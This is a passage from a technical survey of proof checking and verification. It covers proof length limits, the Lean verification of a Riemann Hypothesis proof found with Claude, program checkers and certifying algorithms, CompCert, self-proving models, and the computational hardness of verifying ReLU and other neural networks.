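One rule in Necula and Lee's logic allows a proof to conclude Q from P and "P implies Q". To check a use of this rule, a program only has to compare formulas that are already written down. A program trying to prove Q has to choose P, and Q does little to narrow the choice. In the array example, the right choice was a clause of the precondition, but for a hard theorem it may be a lemma that nobody has thought of.

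Someone also has to choose a loop invariant that is strong enough to prove the read safe and that stays true after each pass through the loop. Checking a proposed invariant is routine. Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C code.

The supplier can use any method to find the proof, including guesswork, because the host relies only on the finished proof. The supplier also searches only once, on its own machines, no matter how many hosts later check the proof.

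When proofs can be any length, finding one is provably harder than checking one. Checking a given proof always finishes, but no algorithm can determine for every statement of first-order logic whether it has a proof. When the length is limited, finding a proof is only conjectured to be harder. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is in NP, since the proof is the certificate. If P equalled NP, a program could find a proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Kurt Gödel asked essentially whether such a program exists in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, and the question is still open. Even if P and NP differ, only the worst cases have to be hard, and the packet filters' proofs took seconds to find.

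### How long a proof can get

Checking a proof is fast relative to its length, but an enormous proof can still take a long time to check. Necula and Lee point out that their proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the program. At each if-statement, the generator writes out the conditions that the later code requires twice, once for each branch, so twenty if-statements in a row can produce about a million copies. Adding an invariant between two if-statements prevents the doubling at that point, because the generator then handles the code on each side separately. The supplier has to come up with the invariant, but the proof can become much shorter.

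Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a far larger proof in 2016, for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is whether one can colour each number from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They found that this is possible for n up to 7,824 and impossible for any larger n. A valid colouring of the first 7,824 numbers is a certificate and takes up less than a kilobyte, at one bit per number. Their proof that no colouring works for 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes. They also published a 68-gigabyte compressed version, from which others can reconstruct and check the full proof.

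Nobody has shown that this proof has to be so long. For some statements, it has been proved that every proof must be long, at least within a particular proof system. The pigeonhole principle states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a hole to themselves if there are only n holes. Written as a logical formula, it has one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. *Resolution* is a proof system with a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with n.

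People prove the pigeonhole principle in a few lines by counting, which resolution cannot conveniently express. Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that the principle has proofs of polynomial length if a proof may also introduce new variables as abbreviations for combinations of old ones. Haken's result therefore reflects a limitation of resolution, not the difficulty of the principle.

Perhaps some better system gives every such formula a short proof. Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that this is possible only if NP equals coNP. They counted as a proof system any method in which every formula that is true under all assignments has a proof, no false claim has one, and a program can check proofs in polynomial time. Their argument is short:

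- If some system had polynomial-length proofs for all these formulas, the proofs would be short certificates for "this formula is true under every assignment". That question is as hard as any in coNP, so every question in coNP would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal.
- If the two classes are equal, every such formula has a short certificate, and the program that checks the certificates is itself a proof system with short proofs.

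If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists expect, then every proof system has an infinite family of true formulas whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial in the formulas' size, though not necessarily exponentially. The result concerns infinite families because any single true formula has a one-line proof in a system that includes it as an axiom.

In theories as strong as the set theory ZF, no computable function of a statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If one existed, we could use it to solve the halting problem. To decide whether program p halts on input x, we would compute the bound for the statement "p halts on x" and check every proof up to that length. If p halts on x, ZF can prove it by tracing the run, so finding no proof would mean that p runs forever.

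### A 17-million-line proof

These results did not indicate whether the Riemann Hypothesis had a proof of manageable length, or any proof at all. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2. The zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a Lean library and a four-page note but no conventional paper.

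Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude proposed and developed many of the arguments. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Mint (2026) quotes their joint statement, which expresses "full confidence" in it and gives its size as 17 million lines. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports the following figures from it:

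| Item | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of Lean | 17,374,215 |
| Files, all of which compiled | 175,187 |
| Time for the checker nanoda | about 27 min 42 s |
| Time for the checker con-leche | about 3 min 15 s |

Somebody who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 16 years to get through it.

The checking times cover only the last stage. Lean source files contain tactics, which are programs, so one first has to compile the library and export the finished proof as a file with no code to run. Dozens of people did this independently and got the same file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. Exporting also protects the checkers from any malicious code in the sources. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect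 proof.

A third checker, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 modules, though five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. Some of his checks took much longer than a few minutes. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that his log showed Lean's official kernel still checking the full export on 22 November, although Mint lists that kernel among the checkers behind the joint statement.

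### What the check established

A checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement. It cannot confirm that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out on the day of the release. In proof-carrying code, the host deals with this by generating the formula itself. Here, the formula came from Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib. The verifiers confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version, so they didn't have to rely on a statement that he or Claude had written.

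They also had to rule out hidden assumptions, since anyone could prove the Riemann Hypothesis in one line using a library that included it as an axiom. Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The joint statement covers the original hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not for the wider families about which mathematicians have made similar conjectures. The result for Dirichlet L-functions is useful even to people who never look at the proof. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that he could prove correct only by assuming a generalised Riemann hypothesis.

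A host can safely run a packet filter without anyone understanding the proof, because the proof only has to establish that the filter is safe. But mathematicians wanted to know why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University as saying that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Alpöge himself says that he has not mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

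The size of the library is a poor guide to how long the proof has to be. Alpöge had said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he called that figure a joke and said most of the material was probably unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects mathematicians working together could produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

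Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has compressed the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. The article doesn't name the team, so this needs confirmation. A shorter Lean proof would be as easy to check as the original.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. In early December the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its rules normally require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

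## Proving the producer correct or checking each output

The people who certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis didn't need to know how reliable Claude is, because they checked the proof itself. The alternative is to prove that a program is always right and then use its outputs without checking them. Engineers use both strategies, sometimes in the same program, and the two fail in different ways.

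### Checking one answer

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, set a narrower goal than verifying a program: to find out whether its answer to one particular input is right. Their *program checker* takes a program P and an input x, and may also run P on other inputs. Apart from a small probability of error, it has to meet two conditions:

- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P's answer to x.
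- If P's answer to x is wrong, the checker rejects it.

If P is right about x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may do either.

One of their examples is graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. That relabelling is a certificate for "isomorphic", but "not isomorphic" has no obvious certificate. When P answers "not isomorphic", the checker picks one of the two graphs by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels, and runs P to test whether the result is isomorphic to the first graph. If the two graphs are not isomorphic, a correct P always identifies which one the checker picked. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so P's answer matches the coin only half the time. The probability that a wrong answer passes 20 rounds is less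 than one in a million.

### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds had published a simpler random check in 1977. Suppose someone supplies three n × n tables of numbers (matrices) A, B and C, and claims that C = AB. Multiplying A by B with the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. The test avoids this:

1. Toss a coin n times to get a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
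3. Accept if A(Br) = Cr.

Each of the three products takes n² multiplications. If C = AB, the test always accepts. If not, let D = AB − C. Some entry of D, say D<sub>ij</sub>, isn't zero, and the test can accept only if every entry of Dr is zero, including

$$(Dr)_i = D_{ij}\,r_j + \sum_{k \ne j} D_{ik}\,r_k$$

With all other coin tosses fixed, the two possible values of r<sub>j</sub> give results that differ by the nonzero entry D<sub>ij</sub>, so at most one result is zero. The test therefore accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and k independent repetitions reduce this bound to 2<sup>−k</sup>.

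For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of C should be 50. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the test misses the error. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) but Cr is (41, 94), so the test rejects. Two of the four possible lists expose the error.

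For n = 1,000, the schoolbook method needs a billion multiplications, while 20 repetitions of the test need 60 million. The error probability comes only from the checker's random choice of r, so it holds for every wrong C, as long as whoever supplied C couldn't predict r. A fixed check has no such guarantee. For example, casting out nines, an old check for multiplication, always misses two swapped digits in an otherwise correct answer.

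### Certifying algorithms

A program can make checking easier by supplying a certificate with each answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that for complex tasks only programs that do so are satisfactory. One of their examples is the greatest common divisor of two non-negative integers a and b, not both zero. The certificate for an answer g is a pair of integers x and y, and the checker confirms two facts:

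- g = xa + yb.
- g divides both a and b.

The integers x and y can be used to prove that g is the greatest common divisor of a and b. Any common divisor of a and b also divides xa + yb, which equals g, so none is larger than g, and g is itself a common divisor.

For 252 and 198, the answer is 18 with x = 4 and y = −5. The checker computes 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18 and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. Both checks are necessary. The number 6 divides 252 and 198, but no integers x and y produce it, because every combination is a multiple of 18. The number 36 equals 8 × 252 − 10 × 198 but doesn't divide 198.

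An extended version of Euclid's algorithm finds x and y along with g:

```
def egcd(a, b):          # a >= b >= 0 and a > 0
    if b == 0:
        return a, 1, 0
    g, x, y = egcd(b, a % b)
    return g, y, x - (a // b) * y
```

The 2010 preprint of *Certifying Algorithms* omits the final factor, written `* y` here, from the last line. For 36 and 18, the procedure as printed returns the right answer, 18, with the coefficients 0 and −1. A checker would reject this output because 0 · 36 + (−1) · 18 is −18. A user therefore can't tell from a rejection whether the answer or the certificate is wrong.

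Programmers make similar mistakes in important software. *GCD*, from June 2026, describes an attempt to verify the extended GCD algorithm in Go's standard library, which uses it to generate cryptographic keys. The code was supposed to be a direct port from another library, but it updated the coefficients differently and accepted a wider range of inputs, and each change broke the reasoning that makes the algorithm work. Verification can find such a mistake before it affects any output, while a checker needs no proof about the code but finds the mistake only when a wrong output appears.

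Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher came to certificates through a bug of their own. In 1991 LEDA, their library of algorithms, gained a program for deciding whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. The algorithm was well known to be correct, but two years later a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. They needed some days to find the mistake in the code. They then changed the program to justify a "no" by pointing out a part of the graph that is a stretched version of one of two small non-planar graphs. Every non-planar graph contains such a part, but a user doesn't need to know this theorem to see that the graph isn't planar.

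At first the certificate slowed the program, whose running time grew with the square of the graph's size instead of in proportion to it. Mehlhorn and Näher needed some time to develop a certifying version as fast as the original. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also prove that a program with a formal proof of correctness can be made certifying with little loss of speed. But the construction is artificial, and people still have to invent useful certificates for each problem.

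### Compilers

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote a C compiler called CompCert and proved in Rocq that it translates correctly. Roughly, their theorem is:

For every C program S without undefined behaviour, if CompCert translates S into an assembly program A, then A has the same observable behaviour as S.

An operation has undefined behaviour if the C standard does not define its result, as when a signed integer overflows. The theorem also gives no guarantee when CompCert stops with an error message instead of producing A.

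In 1998 Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation*, proposed checking each translation a compiler makes instead of proving the compiler correct. They considered such a proof extremely complex, and pointed out that it must be redone whenever the compiler changes, which discourages improvements. In their method, an analyser compares the source program with the compiler's output. It produces either a proof that the output implements the source, which a very simple proof checker then confirms, or a counterexample in which the two behave differently. The proof shows that the output does what the source does, whereas proof-carrying code uses a proof to show that a program obeys a safety policy.

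Their example is a small program in SIGNAL, a language for embedded systems, that reads a number, counts down to 1, and then reads the next number. The compiler turns this into a C function that runs repeatedly. During a run, the C variables pass through intermediate values that have no counterpart in SIGNAL, so a direct comparison fails. But near the end of each run, they match one step of the SIGNAL program. If the inputs are 3 and 5, for instance, successive runs give 3, 2, 1 and then 5. The analyser has to prove that the states at this point always form a possible sequence of SIGNAL states.

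CompCert combines the two strategies. A compiler must decide which variables to keep in the processor's few registers. Two variables can't share a register while the program still needs both values, and finding the best assignment is NP-hard. CompCert uses an unverified program to choose an assignment by rules of thumb, and a validator then checks that every instruction reads the right value. Leroy's team proved that whenever the validator accepts, the code behaves as it did before the assignment. If a bug in the unverified program produces a wrong assignment, the validator rejects it and CompCert stops with an error, so the theorem about the whole compiler still holds. The validator doesn't check whether the assignment is efficient, so a poor one can still slow the compiled program. CompCert's parser works similarly. An untrusted tool generates its tables, and a verified validator checks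 them once, when someone builds the compiler.

### What random testing found

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the majority was probably wrong. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard of the time, since correct compilers can produce different outputs for programs with undefined behaviour.

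Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, 79 of them in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, and the compiled function returned true. The bug counts can't be used to rank the compilers, because the researchers did most of their testing on GCC and LLVM.

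CompCert had bugs too. Six wrong translations came from its front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. In one, the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` evaluated to false, although −1 is less than both possible values of the right-hand side. Two more bugs occurred because CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the oversized numbers.

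Csmith found optimisation bugs in every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time. This is good evidence that the proof worked, though only for the features that Csmith used, which did not include floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory. In later tests, two million more random programs exposed no wrong translations in newer versions of CompCert. GCC and LLVM's C compiler did nearly as well with their optimisers switched off, with one error between them, but CompCert produces faster code than they do in that mode.

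### Trained networks

For a neural network, the producer is the training process. Training adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its average error on a set of examples, and nobody has proved that this yields a network that is right on every input. Certified training makes networks easier to verify, but each one must still be verified separately. We can therefore verify each trained network, which amounts to proving a producer of answers correct, or check each answer the network gives.

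In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to produce answers that can be checked. Given an input x, such a *self-proving model* gives an answer y and then tries to prove to a verifier V that y is correct. V is an ordinary program that people write for one task and prove sound. In this *interactive proof*, V may send the model several queries in turn, some of them chosen at random, as in Blum and Kannan's check for graphs.

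The verifier has a guarantee for every input and every possible model P, even one with unlimited computing power that knows V's code:

$$\text{if } y \text{ is wrong, then } \Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P] \le s$$

where s is a small number called the soundness error. The model has only an average-case guarantee. A model is β-self-proving if it convinces V with probability at least β when x comes from a given distribution of inputs. It then also gives correct answers with probability at least β − s.

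When s is zero, every accepted answer is correct. Otherwise, s is the chance that V accepts a given wrong answer, which differs from the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. Suppose s is 1% and a model is right, and can prove it, on only 1% of inputs. V then accepts the right answers and up to about 1% of the wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted answers could be wrong. Repeating the questioning reduces s.

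### Training a model to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. One, *Transcript Learning*, trains the model to imitate complete records of successful proofs, each with an input, a correct answer and the exchange that convinced V. An existing algorithm can often generate these records. Otherwise, one can sometimes choose a solution first and then build a problem to fit it. For example, factorising p − 1 for a large prime p is hard, but one can multiply some primes together, add 1, and test whether the result is prime. After a few attempts, this usually yields a prime p along with the factors of p − 1. The drawback is that the model may learn patterns from the way the problems were built.

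In *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF), the model generates its own answers and proofs. Whenever the verifier V accepts an attempt, training makes that answer and proof more likely. On average, these updates move the model in the direction that increases its success rate fastest. The model has to succeed sometimes from the start, because training reinforces only accepted attempts.

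The researchers tried both methods on greatest common divisors, with the certificate described above and s = 0. They trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
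| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

RLVF took four million rounds of training, compared with 100,000 for Transcript Learning. The best model also saw some steps of Euclid's algorithm during training. It proved 96.0% of its answers, answered another 2.6% correctly but without a valid proof, and got 1.4% wrong. The verifier rejects both of the last two groups, so the user loses some correct answers but never accepts a wrong one.

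The experiment tests only whether a model can learn to prove its answers, since nobody needs a neural network to compute greatest common divisors. Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning is expected to produce a self-proving model, but under a mathematical assumption (concavity) that generally fails for deep networks. They have no such theorem for RLVF. Their methods also require a separate model and a sound verifier for each task. No one knows how to write such a verifier for a question such as whether an essay is fair to its subject.

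Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used method for training large language models, implements RLVF with an extra term in the training objective, according to Amit and colleagues. But developers often use it with a weaker check, such as comparing the model's final answer with a known one. A new question has no known answer to compare with, so a user of the finished model gets no guarantee about any particular answer. Other researchers have trained the verifier as well, which can make a model's explanations easier for people to follow but gives up the proof of soundness. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) extends the idea to evaluating models.

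### Costs and failures

A proof about the producer is worth the effort when the producer rarely changes and has to handle many inputs. Checking each output makes more sense when the producer changes often or when nobody understands it well enough to prove anything about it, and both are true of most neural networks.

| Strategy | Cost | If the producer is wrong | When there is no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
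| Prove the producer correct (CompCert) | A large proof, revised whenever the producer changes; no check per output | Impossible within the scope of the theorem; outside it, no warning | The compiler stops with an error |
| Random check (Freivalds) | About 3n² multiplications per repetition | A wrong product passes k repetitions with probability at most 2<sup>−k</sup> | The product is wrong |
| Certifying algorithm (greatest common divisor) | Designing the certificate; a short check per output | The checker rejects every wrong answer | The answer or the certificate is wrong |
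| Translation validation | A formal model of both languages; a proof for each translation | The analyser finds no valid proof, and may supply a counterexample | The translation is wrong, or the analyser can't find a proof |
| Self-proving model | A verifier for each task; training on proofs; an exchange per answer | The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s | The model fails to prove its answer (4% of the time in the best experiment) |

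A failed check does not supply the right answer. If the output is a matrix product or a compiled program, the user can run another program or report a bug. A controller that has to steer an aircraft several times a second can't wait, so it needs a fallback for every rejected output. Its designers have to show that the fallback is safe.

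## How hard it is to verify neural networks in general

A controller needs no fallback if its designers can prove in advance that its network never gives a dangerous output. For feed-forward ReLU networks, in which values pass through the layers only once, an algorithm can determine whether any given linear property holds. But the algorithm can take far too long, and no known method is fast enough for every network.

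### Why an algorithm exists

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to these networks because they always finish after a fixed number of steps. That alone doesn't make verification possible, since a network that takes real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs. But a ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions and is linear on each.

A ReLU is either active and outputs its input unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, every neuron computes a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. For example, the three-neuron network for max(a, b) has 2³ = 8 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Four of them each cover a region of the plane, and within each region the output is always a or always b.

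As Cordeiro and colleagues note, the preconditions and postconditions that verifiers handle are mostly linear, meaning that they compare weighted sums with constants. A verifier can check such a property as follows:

1. Choose which ReLUs are active.
2. Write down the inequalities that an input must satisfy to produce this combination, meet the precondition and break the postcondition.
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, to look for an input that satisfies all of them.
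4. Repeat for every combination. If no such input exists for any of them, the property holds.

Linear programming takes polynomial time, but k ReLUs have 2<sup>k</sup> combinations. An ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) covers a much wider range of properties. An algorithm can decide whether any statement built from ReLU networks and linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is" is true. One such statement is that a loan-assessment network gives the same decision to any two applicants who differ only in gender. Another is that every possible output value comes from some input.

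### Turning a formula into a network

A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that finding a violation is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT formulas into networks. 3-SAT is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or".

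Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes

$$c(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

This clause is false only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The ReLU's input is then 1, so c = 0. For the other seven assignments, the input is zero or negative, so c = 1.

The network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, however. If every input is 1/2, the three terms of any clause add up to 3/2, the ReLU outputs zero, and the clause counts as true. This would make every formula look satisfiable. To exclude such inputs, choose a number ε between 0 and 1/2 and add, for each variable,

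$$b(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \epsilon)$$

- From x = 0 to x = ε, only the first term is positive, and b falls from ε to 0.
- From ε to 1 − ε, both terms are zero.
- From 1 − ε to 1, only the second term is positive, and b rises from 0 to ε.

So b equals ε only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues used this function too, but required only that its output lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x from 0 to 1 meets that requirement, so the original proof fails. They repaired it by requiring the output to equal one exact value, with ε = 1/2.

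For a formula with n variables and m clauses, let the network's output be the sum

$$y(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} b(x_i)$$

No clause contributes more than 1, and no variable contributes more than ε. The output therefore reaches m + nε only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property

$$\text{for all } x \in [0,1]^n:\quad y(x) < m + n\epsilon$$

holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

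Bollig's example is the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or x₄). Its network has 11 ReLUs, two for each variable and one for each clause. With ε = 1/4, the limit is 3 + 4 × 1/4 = 4. The input (1, 1, 1, 0) gives an output of exactly 4, so it breaks the property and satisfies the formula. Setting every input value to 1/2 gives only 3.

Writing down the network takes little longer than reading the formula. A polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

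Verification stays hard even for heavily restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, like the one above. They also prove that it stays NP-hard if every weight and constant in a network is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. A network with one input can still be complicated, because two neurons can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, and 30 such folds in a row cut it into about a billion pieces.

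Limiting the number of ReLUs makes verification easier. Sälzer and Lange show that for any fixed limit, verification takes time polynomial in the size of the rest of the network.

### Short counterexamples and long proofs

An input that breaks the property certifies the violation, but the certificate is short only if the input doesn't take too many digits to write down. Katz and colleagues overlooked this, and Sälzer and Lange supplied the missing argument. A violating input makes a particular combination of ReLUs active. Finding an input that has the same combination and also breaks the property is a linear programming problem. If such a problem has rational coefficients and can be solved, it has a solution of polynomial length. So every violated property has a short counterexample, and deciding whether some input breaks the property is in NP.

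Whether the property holds is the opposite question, and it is *coNP-complete*, which means that it is in coNP and as hard as any problem in that class. Even quite simple properties can be this hard to check. To show that a control system is stable, engineers may use a network V to measure how far the system is from rest. They then need V to be 0 at the resting point and positive everywhere else in some region. *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that checking this condition is coNP-complete. Most of the work is finding the network's linear regions and their corners.

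When a property holds, a verifier can always prove it one region at a time. In each region, the inequalities that describe a violation have no solution. The verifier can give a short proof of this by multiplying the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. But the number of regions can be exponential, so the whole proof can be exponentially long.

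A better proof system might shorten many of these proofs. But if NP and coNP differ, Cook and Reckhow's argument applies here too, and no system has short proofs for every network that satisfies its property. So the proofs that the verification competition's organisers hope to require may be impractically long for some networks.

### Approximate answers

Many tools compute an upper bound on a network's output instead of its exact maximum. Guaranteeing even a reasonably tight bound is NP-hard. The proof starts from a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses.

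*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) turns such a formula into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. When the inputs are 0 or 1, each true clause adds 1/3 to the output and each false clause adds nothing. Rounding inputs between 0 and 1 to the nearest whole number never lowers the output, so fractional inputs cannot raise the maximum. For a formula with m clauses, the maximum output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3m if every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses.

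Suppose a fast tool always gave an upper limit no more than 10% above the true maximum. Its limit would be at least m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 0.33m for the others, so the tool could tell the two kinds apart. Unless P equals NP, every fast tool must therefore give a limit more than 10% above the true maximum on some networks.

Estimating a network's lowest output to within an absolute error of less than 1/4 is also NP-hard. In the networks of *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, the lowest output is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/2 if it isn't, so such an estimate would show whether the formula is satisfiable.

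### Other kinds of network

**Smooth activations.** Many networks use curved functions such as the sigmoid or tanh instead of the ReLU. For networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU, nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide every statement in Bollig's language. Such an algorithm exists if and only if one exists for statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function, which is an open question that Alfred Tarski raised. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), verification remains hard for all the common smooth activations in networks with at most six neurons per layer, even if the verifier may give either answer in borderline cases.

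**Quantised networks** store every number in a fixed number of bits, so they have finitely many possible inputs and verification is decidable. It isn't necessarily easier than with real numbers. In 2021 Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification can use operations on individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP and coNP.

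**Recurrent networks.** A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. Bollig considers networks that use ReLUs to update the state and a sigmoid to compute the output, and asks whether any sequence gets a score of at least 1/2. The problem is undecidable because a sequence can have any length. If we limit the length, there are finitely many sequences to try.

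*Iterated Narrow Networks* shows how much the number of steps matters. It considers a ReLU network with at most four neurons per layer that runs repeatedly on its own output, and asks for an estimate of the worst output to within less than 1/4. There are three cases:

- If the problem's description has one symbol for each permitted repetition, the task is NP-hard.
- If it gives the limit as an ordinary number, so that ten digits can stand for billions of repetitions, the task is NEXP-hard. NEXP is like NP but with exponentially long certificates, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists for a NEXP-hard problem, even if P equals NP.
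- If there is no limit, the task is undecidable.

A message-passing graph network takes a graph as input, and each point in the graph repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. In 2023 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved that when such networks classify whole graphs of unlimited size, no algorithm can always decide whether some graph produces a given kind of output. For networks that classify single points, an algorithm can decide this if each point has at most a fixed number of neighbours.

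**Transformers** are the networks behind large language models. Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange showed in 2024 that it is undecidable whether an idealised transformer encoder, with exact arithmetic and inputs of any length, accepts at least one input. With fixed-width arithmetic the problem becomes decidable, but it is NEXP-hard in some cases. A real language model also has a maximum input length, so in principle one could try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>4,699</sup> inputs of 1,000 tokens.

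### The same network can be easy or hard

These results don't predict how long it takes to verify a given network. NP-hardness means that, unless P equals NP, every fast algorithm fails on some networks. The proof uses networks whose weights encode a formula, and even those networks are hard to verify only for some properties.

A ReLU is *unstable* if its input can be positive or negative within the set of inputs considered, and only unstable ReLUs require splitting into cases. In the network y(x) from the 3-SAT proof, with ε = 1/4, all the ReLUs can be unstable when the inputs range from 0 to 1, but none are if the precondition limits every input to between 0.4 and 0.6. Both ReLUs in each b(x) are then inactive, and so is the ReLU for each clause, because the clause's three terms add up to at least 1.2. The output is therefore always m, which is below m + nε, so the property holds for any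 formula. If 20 of an ACAS Xu network's 300 ReLUs are unstable, about a million combinations remain instead of 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. This helps in verifying local robustness, because its region is small.

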